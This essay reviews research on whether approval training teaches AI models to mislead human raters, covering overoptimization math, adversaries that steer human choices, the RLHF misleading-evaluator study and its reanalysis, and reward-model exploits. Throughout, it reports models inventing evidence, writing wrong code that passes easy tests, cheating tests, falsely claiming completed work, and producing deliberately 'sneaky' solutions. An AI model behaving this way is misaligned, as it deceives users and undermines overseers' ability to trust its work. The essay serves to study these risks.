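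Approval training doesn't need gradients from the evaluator, which weakens the related objection that nobody can read gradients from a brain. White-box attackers use gradients to work out which small changes would move the verdict, but best-of-n sampling uses only a ranking, and reinforcement learning uses only scores. Gradients also help less with text, where the early attacks on chatbots mostly failed even though the attackers could read the models' internals. Without gradients from people, the search is more likely to find broad weaknesses that many wordings can exploit than a peculiar string that works for no apparent reason.

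### A second, slower look

People also have more than one way of judging an answer. They may like it at first and then notice on reflection that it doesn't make sense, and the researcher who objected to Wei Dai's post relied on this kind of check. In the best-of-n example, suppose that careful thought lets the judge catch and discard 90% of the wrong answers that look best at first sight. Only 1 answer in 1,000 is then a wrong one that gets past the judge. With a hundred candidates, the judge keeps a wrong answer 9.5% of the time instead of 63%, but with a thousand candidates the figure is 63% again.

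If a check catches nine errors in ten, finding one that passes takes ten times as many attempts. That may be enough protection against a human salesman, but a reward model can easily score ten times as many candidates. The check helps far more if no errors get past it, or if those that do are less convincing than the right answers. Either is possible but not guaranteed, and whether one holds probably differs between a short proof and a long policy memo. Raters on a deadline may also skip the check.

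*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* similarly argues that scalable oversight, which gives evaluators AI assistance, can protect people from being tricked but fails on inputs that are adversarial to both the person and the assistant.

### Noisy labels

Neural networks can learn well even when many training labels are wrong. In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues added randomness to the simulated rater's choices, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels disagreed with the gold scores. The proxies still improved with more data in roughly the same way, though the formula fit slightly less well. This result might suggest that raters' mistakes matter little.

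However, the errors in that experiment were random and most likely when the two responses were almost equally good. Random errors cancel out across many raters. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if some feature of the answers leaves each rater with only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that chance further. A reward model trained on such data learns the raters' mistaken preference as reliably as it would have learned the correct one.

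Gao and colleagues work out what random error does to the outcome of optimization. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among outputs whose proxy score is s above average, the true quality is on average above its own mean by

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise wastes part of the optimization, but more optimization never makes the output worse. The gold scores in their experiments did fall, so noise cannot be the only cause. They mainly attribute the proxies' failures to outputs unlike the training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and apply this rule to answers so long that it fails.

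The objection therefore holds for hurried raters who click the wrong button and for much ordinary disagreement, but not for errors that raters share.

### Fresh ratings

Developers can also keep collecting ratings while the model trains. The reward model only has to be right about the outputs the current policy produces, and new comparisons can correct it before the policy changes further. Using their formula, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training over a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

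Wolf and colleagues tried this over four rounds, with a simulated rater of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. In the first round, the gold score fell below the starting model's once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the original model worked best. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Runs that continued from an already overoptimized policy often failed to recover, so late corrections may not reverse overoptimization.

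This is good evidence that fresh ratings reduce exploits of the reward model. But the simulated rater was never fooled, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to exploits of a human rater. In real training, fresh ratings correct only the exploits that raters recognize, so over several rounds the exploits that remain should increasingly be ones that also fool people. Fresh ratings might then reduce the number of exploits while making the remaining ones harder to notice.

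### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to AI systems that do research. They examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. Some of that research, such as deciding how much a test on a small, weak model reveals about a powerful one, has no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

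Suppose half of an agent's mistakes are obvious, and reviewers catch 95% of them, while the other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 20%. If training removes exactly the mistakes that reviewers catch, fewer than half of the original mistakes remain, and 94% of those are subtle. The agent's research has improved, but a second review by the same people would find only about a quarter of the remaining mistakes, down from more than half in the first review. Anyone who judged the agent by how often reviewers found mistakes would overestimate the improvement.

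Bowkis and colleagues think research by AI agents could contain more errors than comparable human research, partly because agents can produce it faster than people can check it. They add that agents may make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to, and that agents built from the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe provide much less reassurance if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

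The paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. As evidence about current systems, it cites convincing but false mathematical proofs, unfinished work that models oversold, cases where models exploited flaws in how a task was scored, and developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures fit the expectation that misleading output is most common when no correct answer is available. They don't show that training has made errors harder to see, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. To measure the problem directly, they propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI agents, tries to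 find them.

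## Laboratory experiments: machines trained to steer people's choices

The overoptimization experiments did not show whether an exploit found against a model of a judge also works on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this with simple games. They trained one network to imitate people who had played a game, trained a second network to steer the first one's choices, and then had new people play against the second.

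### Building the adversary

The method has three steps.

1. People play the game under ordinary conditions, and a recurrent neural network learns to predict each person's next choice. The network keeps an internal summary of what the person has chosen and seen so far, and updates it after every round. Dezfouli and colleagues call this network the learner model.
2. The researchers freeze the learner model and train a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary sets the rewards or images that come next, and it scores points when the learner model makes the choices the researchers have picked as the goal.
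3. New people play against the trained adversary. The learner model now only follows each person's choices and passes its summary of them to the adversary.

Training the adversary on people from the start would have been possible in principle but slow, because it needed a great deal of practice. For the first game, the researchers trained it for up to 900,000 iterations under each of 18 settings and kept the version that did best in simulation. The learner model therefore stands in for people, as the reward model does in approval training, except that it predicts their choices instead of their ratings.

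### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first game, a person chose between a left and a right square 100 times. A smiley face meant the choice had earned one cent, and a sad face meant it had earned nothing. The adversary's goal was to make people favor one square, the target. Before each choice, it set whether each square would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The person saw only the result for the chosen square.

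The learner model was based on data from 484 people. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might produce. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the learner model, so about three-quarters of the simulated effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. The adversary may also have exploited quirks of the learner model that people don't share.

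Its main tactic was to assign the other square's rewards to trials on which the person was unlikely to choose that square, so that most of them went unseen. Suppose someone is 90% likely to choose the target on 25 of the trials and 60% likely on the other 75. If the adversary assigns all 25 of each square's rewards to the trials with the 90% likelihood, the person will on average collect 22.5 rewards from the target and 2.5 from the other square. The target will have produced a reward 33% of the times the person chose it, and the other square only 8%, even though the adversary assigned them the same number of rewards.

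In simulated games, the adversary first created a preference for the target with an unbroken run of rewards. Once the learner model favored the target, the adversary rewarded it only now and then, which hardly weakened the preference and saved rewards for later. If the learner model started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In one game, the learner model tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. After such a try, the adversary placed the other square's reward on the next trial, when the learner model was unlikely to choose that square.

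It is debatable whether the people who favored the target made a mistake. Choosing the same square every time would have earned exactly 25 cents, whichever square it was. Preferring the target was also a reasonable conclusion from the biased sample of evidence people had seen, much as the councillor's conclusion was from true sentences about the bypass. But the preference fails the consistency test, since the adversary could presumably have produced the opposite preference by swapping the two squares' rewards. The experiment therefore shows more about what someone who controls the evidence can do than about flaws in human reasoning.

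Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary for Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate Q of the reward from each option. After each reward r, it changes the estimate for the chosen option to Q + α(r − Q), where α sets how fast it learns, and it tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but its success rate was only 58.1% against the learner model trained on people. The adversary built for people had a success rate of only 55.2% against Q-learners. These results, all from simulations, suggest that a search needs a fairly accurate model of people to find much that works on them. In vision, some attacks transfer to people even without such a model. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, found that tiny changes designed to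 make a classifier label a picture as a cat also made people slightly but reliably more likely to pick that picture as the more cat-like of two.

Another limitation was that the learner model was trained on ordinary games, so it might predict poorly in the unusual ones the adversary created. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce this problem. They suggest that future work could test an adversary on people, retrain the learner model on the results and repeat. This resembles collecting fresh ratings during approval training, but here it would make the attack on people more accurate.

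### The choice-engineering competition

The game with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). The competition was meant to test whether quantitative models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Contestants could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapts to each person's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, so nobody can try them all, but a contestant with a model of how people choose can search for the schedule that works best on the model.

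Dan and Loewenstein used simulated Q-learners to illustrate the value of a good model. A simple rule of thumb, putting the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, led the learners to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimized for Q-learning achieved 64%. One optimized for CATIE, a different model of human choice, did worse than the rule of thumb, at 53%.

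CATIE did much better with people. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a news release on the results, reports that more than 3,000 people took part and that a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective, significantly outperforming schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. *Behind RaCaS*, a contestant's account, instead reports that first place among all entries went to an adaptive program the contestant designed with Oren Amsalem, which got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The two accounts may describe different tracks, since the organizers planned to judge fixed and adaptive entries separately.

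The contestants' result is almost the same as the trained adversary's 70%, and two doctoral students achieved it with an idea about psychology. Colleagues who tried their early schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. So the students made the target give rewards in a regular pattern, with gaps that grew as a person kept choosing it, and made the pattern less predictable for a while whenever the person chose something else. The students don't claim to know whether predictability, a sense of control or something else explains the result.

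The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it gives no sign that the automated search found a weakness that human designers couldn't find. The contestants' best fixed schedule, which was the same for everyone, reached about 64%, so adapting to each person wasn't essential. The advantage of the automated method is that nobody has to think of the weakness first, which makes it easy to apply to other tasks.

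### Rare signals and repaid trust

Dezfouli and colleagues' second game has a clear right answer in every round. A person sees 350 images in quick succession and must press the space bar for a common image, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The common image makes up 90% of the total. The adversary can only change the order of the images, and it receives no information about how the person is doing.

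The learner model was fitted to data from 770 people. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the images in random order. These averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so they describe fairly attentive players. In the original data, people made more errors on rare images late in the game, and the adversary moved more of those images toward the end. It didn't put them all together, probably because people would then have become alert to them.

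Two extra errors in 350 rounds is a small effect, though Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. The result is direct evidence for the weak claim, because the adversary made people commit an ordinary lapse more often without showing them a misleading image. A reviewer who checks long runs of sound work for an occasional flaw does a broadly similar job, and might also miss more flaws if they came in an unfavorable order.

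In the third game, which involves trust, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can pass any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that part, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. To build the learner model, the researchers recorded how 232 people invested when the repayments were random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment.

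The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sometimes sent back as much as 75% to encourage larger investments. The adversary earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. It learned this tactic, which is familiar from confidence tricks, from records of how people respond to repayments, without being programmed to use it.

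The other adversary, tested on 155 people, was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If a person invested 10 of the 20 units, the trustee received 30, and sending back about a third left each side with 20. It also started with high repayments when investments were small, because bigger investments gave it more room to even out the totals later. The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments. The same method can therefore steer people toward a fair or an unfair outcome, depending on the goal the designers set.

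### Who is susceptible

These results are averages, and some people may be much easier to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion*, an abstract by George, Iyer and colleagues on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, claims that a person's susceptibility can be predicted before any steering begins. The researchers fitted very small recurrent networks to people's choices in a two-option game and a go/no-go game like the one with circles and triangles. They then looked for the networks' fixed points, which are the preferences a person would settle into if the same event kept happening.

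In the two-option game, the fixed point for choices that earned nothing moved from −0.24 without an adversary to +1.11 with one. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing the target, someone who kept getting nothing would settle at a 44% chance of choosing it without the adversary and 75% with it. People's fixed points beforehand correlated with their susceptibility at r = −0.60, enough to account for about 36% of the variation between people. Separately, 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had started with almost no preference either way.

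The abstract doesn't name the source of the data. The two games match two that Dezfouli and colleagues used, but their paper describes no unsteered session for the people who faced an adversary, and a prediction made in advance would need one. The correlation may also be partly an artifact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting preference, anyone whose starting preference is measured too low by chance will appear to change more, which produces a negative correlation even without a real relationship. The ICML listing doesn't give the work's review status, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

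George and colleagues propose using the method to audit systems that control rewards. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behavior and look for fixed points outside the normal range. This could help the auditor detect steering without seeing the system's code, though changes in taste or circumstances might also move a person's fixed points.

### Winning from a queen down

People who played with the two squares could earn less than a dollar and had little reason to think hard. Chess provides a test with skilled, motivated players. LeelaQueenOdds is a version of the program Leela Chess Zero that starts each game without its queen, the most powerful piece. A person with an extra queen should win with correct play, so anyone who loses has made a mistake.

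An ordinary chess engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the one a person is most likely to answer badly. Leela Chess Zero's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play still fell quickly as they removed more of the engine's pieces. The network sometimes seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board.

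Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that networks trained specifically for handicap games were much stronger. For each network, the developers generated 100,000 to 500,000 games in which a Leela network gave a handicap to networks that imitate human players. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swapped colors. The new network therefore learned to predict human play from one color and could search for moves that people would probably miss.

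A longer search can undo this advantage, because it eventually finds the reply that defeats a trap and so rejects the trap. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a search method that makes engines much stronger in handicap games. In Leela, the method keeps the predictions of the opponent's replies fixed as the search continues, so human mistakes still count in the engine's choice of moves.

By December 2025, people had played 698,000 games against LeelaQueenOdds. One experienced player in Kaufman's discussion had won about 20% of some 1,400 games, and was especially surprised by how often the engine escaped lost positions through stalemate. Järviniemi, whose account is in the *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory*, needed more than fifty games to win one when each side had one minute plus one second per move, but could compete with three minutes plus two seconds per move. Järviniemi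 felt the engine attacking weak spots but couldn't do much about it.

This success comes partly from Leela being far better at chess than people, not only from modeling them. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports a match at a smaller handicap, in which a network trained against an imitation of strong human play faced the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights. The network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best previous result against grandmasters at this handicap and speed belonged to another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. The difference suggests that training against a model of people helps a lot, but the two engines faced different opponents, and the training also taught Leela's network how to play with pieces missing.

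A person playing chess against an engine also has many chances to make a mistake. In a 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of its opponent's knights, and the games it lost took more than 70 moves on average, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). If a player has a 1% chance on each move of making a mistake that loses the win, the chance of making that mistake at least once in 70 moves is about 50%. An evaluator who supervises a system through many decisions is more exposed than one who gives a single verdict on a finished piece of work, because one bad approval may be enough to do damage.

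Having more time helps people considerably. In the same challenge, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, most of which were played with three minutes per side. The organizers then allowed an extra second per move, and the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating was over 2700, eventually beat it by 20 points to 14. Nobody else who played at the slower speed even tied overall. Kaufman, also a grandmaster, expects the engine's results to get noticeably worse with every added minute. At full queen odds, he usually lost at blitz but won when he had more time. People can therefore catch many of the errors in these games if they aren't rushed, which supports the weak claim more than the strong one. Lenderman, however, had fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move and still lost heavily, though he had a smaller advantage to protect, only an extra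 knight.

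## Training experiments: do language models learn to mislead raters

Dezfouli and colleagues built adversaries to steer people, and they succeeded. Developers who use approval training aren't trying to steer anyone. To test whether this training produces misleading output anyway, researchers can reward a model for approval on a task with known answers, then check whether people accept more of its wrong answers than they did before the training.

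### Two early results

In research on human feedback that Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't. Evaluators compared pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. They had trouble judging depth on the screen, so a hand between the camera and the object looked much like a hand holding it. Nobody had rewarded the hand for deceiving anyone, but training reinforced behavior that evaluators mistook for grasping. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

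*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Raters therefore share an error that a reward model can learn. The study provides less evidence on whether training makes a model better at exploiting such errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that Sharma's team explicitly instructed a model to deceive people in the part of the study with human participants.

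### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues tested whether approval training would produce misleading output even when the model wasn't instructed to mislead. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that puzzle, of which there were 34 on average.

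The evaluators were fairly well qualified. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. These evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model in practice rounds. They paid more for correct verdicts and didn't reveal whether an output came from the model before or after training.

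The experiment measured the same three quantities that the bridge report illustrated: whether an output was correct, whether evaluators approved it, and how highly the training signal scored it. The researchers tried three training signals:

- For reading questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments.
- Also for reading questions, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two chatbots gave the better reply.
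- For programs, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

The last signal is modeled on what evaluators do. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (r = 0.59) than with whether it was actually correct (0.49), and nearly as strongly as they did with another evaluator's verdicts (0.63).

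After training, evaluators approved more of the output, but the share that was correct hardly changed.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

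The last column gives the false positive rate only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted more than half of these wrong answers, even though the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the result could be explained by a few gullible evaluators or by less effort on the trained model's output. Error rates rose for most evaluators, including 71% and 76% of those in the two reading experiments and nine of the ten programmers, though the result for programs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators also did not seem to try less hard with the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on reading questions with either model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained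 model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Most people need about 15 minutes to read 3,700 words, so an evaluator on the reading task had time to look up a few passages but not to read the whole text. Because of the time limits, the experiment is evidence about the weak claim, not the strong one. The researchers say they did not study how the result changes with more or less capable evaluators. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

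### What the trained models did differently

The reading model invented evidence before and after training. The earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed, but the later ones looked authoritative. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of dollar figures, and an evaluator accepted it because the statistics seemed conclusive. The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that appeared to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked them.

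Training also made the arguments more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were less obvious.

Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet evaluators caught only the error in the original model's program, where the clear layout made it easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on testing instead of reading. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first,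 such as reading past the end of a list.

None of this requires much insight into human psychology. A program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones earns the full reward if only the easiest tests count, and it also passes if an evaluator tries only small inputs. The exploit transfers because the tests used for the reward and the evaluators' own checks omit the same cases.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method is almost perfect on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. On the approval-trained model, it did little better than guessing. That model may have been unable to distinguish its wrong programs from its right ones, which would have left nothing for the method to detect.

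In an appendix experiment, the researchers used true correctness as the reward and had evaluators judge the output on 160 of the 250 questions. More of the output was correct, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong output increased much less than it had with the flawed signals. On reading questions, evaluators tended to choose "unsure", since the model was not rewarded for writing a good argument. On programs, their confidence better predicted whether they were right. This suggests that the flawed training signals, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

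### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the flaws in those signals were far worse than in normal approval training. To build on the experiment, they first ran its published code for the reading task with the general reward model. Like Wen and colleagues, they saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen's team had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

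Chandna and colleagues traced this to the text the models received. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage at all, only the question, the two options and the other model's answer and argument. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. This is consistent with the original paper's list of training data, which includes no passage among the task-specific reward model's inputs.

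The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so the setup practically guaranteed that being right would bring no advantage. A model in this position can't do much better than choose a letter and make a good case for it.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. They replaced Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to explain that marked quotations matched the passage word for word. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

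This is good evidence that the original result on reading questions depends heavily on the setup. It has three main limits, which Chandna and colleagues mostly acknowledge.

They reran only one of the three experiments. For the one with the task-specific reward model, they argue from the code that the same problem applies. In the programming experiment, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each answer to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they did not retrain the programming model, and their December 2025 version says they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect on programs.

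They also changed several things at once. To separate the effects, they kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so it clearly depends heavily on having the full text. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises and accuracy falls, did not return. Either the new model or the new instructions must have removed it, and they can't say which. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. It excludes a model whose reward keeps rising while its accuracy stays at chance, even though its arguments might be getting more persuasive.

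Finally, no human evaluators judged the new output. The corrected model still gets 28% of answers wrong, and nobody has measured whether these are more convincing than its wrong answers before training. It could be both more accurate and more misleading. Suppose evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterward, as in the original experiment. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% (0.51 × 0.47) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.70), so users would be slightly better off overall, even though the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

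### How the original team replied

Wen and colleagues replied in the December 2025 version that the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design, meant to simulate the flawed supervision of real evaluators. They still consider the behavior unintended because they had not instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or directly rewarded deception. They argued that a reward model without the article represents evaluators who have too little time to check a long one. They added that common training software shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones, though the leading laboratories probably can. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

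The reply is partly convincing, because developers do ask raters to judge material they have no time to check, and a reward model trained on hurried verdicts would learn little about accuracy. But the original paper presented the experiment as standard training with innocuous practices, and did not mention that the passages had been cut. Chandna and colleagues also note that the human verdicts came from earlier research in which judges who couldn't see the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A developer who noticed that a model could answer only about one question in eight from the text it received would normally fix the problem before training.

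The reanalysis doesn't change the human evaluators' results. They had the full passages, which the reward model lacked, and they still accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training. The experiment is still evidence that arguments optimized to sound right to a poorly informed judge can also mislead better-informed people who are short of time. It is weak evidence about how often normal approval training produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think the risk is plausible, especially for future models.

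The experiment with programs holds up better, for now. In the appendix run, rewarding true correctness largely avoided the problem. If that run used the same shortened puzzle descriptions and length limit, which the paper doesn't say, then those restrictions alone can't have made evaluators accept so many more wrong programs. The evidence still comes from only ten evaluators and one small model, and the training signal only simulated a human tester.

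### Exploits that fool only the reward model

Chandna and colleagues argue that a model probably has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. This is true of the usual training procedure, but exploiting the reward model is not enough to exploit people. Several experiments have optimized text against machine judges. In two of them, people also judged the text and mostly weren't fooled.

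*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that a reward model would score highly after a fixed rule swapped each token for another. The main target was a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark. With one such rule, all 800 scrambled responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same requests, averaging 43.8 compared with 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model was overrating particular patterns that the language model had learned to produce, not nonsense in general.

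One winning response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog was a mix of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages. Zhang and colleagues did not test such responses on raters, but it is hard to imagine anyone approving this one. They had turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which made strange output more likely.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, then compared these attacks with ordinary responses. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred it and the annotators preferred the ordinary response. The success rates against three leading reward models were 100%, 83% and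 79%. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the request, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

In this experiment, an attack counted as successful only if it did not fool people. Exploits found against one reward model also had only a weak effect on the other two, which shared no exploits with each other. If similar networks trained for the same purpose don't share these weaknesses, people are even less likely to share them.

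But the method was bound to find exploits of this kind. It rewarded the attacker for making the two reward models disagree, so it discarded any response that fooled both, which Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation. The search would therefore miss exploits of any flaw that both models had learned from human raters, and those exploits are the most likely to work on people. The high success rates show that reward models have many quirks of their own, but not that their weaknesses are generally different from ours.

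Developers can remove many of these quirks. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the reward model's training data as examples of bad responses. After they repeated the process once, their attack stopped working, and approval training could continue for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. Like fresh ratings, this method removes only the exploits that the people or models checking the responses recognize.

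### Better scores without better ratings

Exploits that produce readable text might seem more likely to transfer. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, using a language model as the judge. They trained a small model to write instructions for a chatbot, and rewarded it when the judge gave the chatbot's answers higher scores. The average score of the chatbot that benefited most rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10. Three judges from other companies, none of them used in training, also gave it higher scores.

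The exploit transferred easily between models but made no measurable difference to human annotators. Without knowing which answers came from the optimized system, they gave it an average score of 6.24, compared with 6.22 for the original. Accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions, averaged over all the chatbots, fell slightly, from 45.9% to 44.2%. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judge responded to clearer layout, since the new answers had distinct paragraphs with explanatory headings.

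The annotators didn't notice anything wrong either. A separate group, who knew what kinds of manipulation to look for, flagged 14% of the optimized answers and 12% of the ordinary ones as manipulated. A developer who relied on the machine's scores would have reported an improvement that didn't exist, and a quick look at the answers probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

These results suggest that an exploit transfers to people when they share the weakness it targets. Gibberish relies on a peculiarity of one network, and tidy headings seem to raise ratings from language models more than ratings from expert annotators. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward model couldn't check arguments against the story and the evaluators had little time to do so, so an invented quotation could work on both. Exploits should transfer best when they target habits that a reward model learned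 from its raters. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it directly, and they differ in many other ways, including how long people had and whether they judged single answers or pairs.

### A model trained to mislead on purpose

A search for convincing wrong answers can find ones that fool people. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to solve school-level mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They retrained the verifier each round, so the sneaky model had to keep finding errors that the improved verifier missed.

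People with limited time then checked the solutions. As the models' training went on, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky model's solutions and more accurate with the helpful model's. The exploits that fooled the small verifier model therefore also fooled people, even though no person had taken part in the search for them and the verifier had learned to resist earlier tricks.

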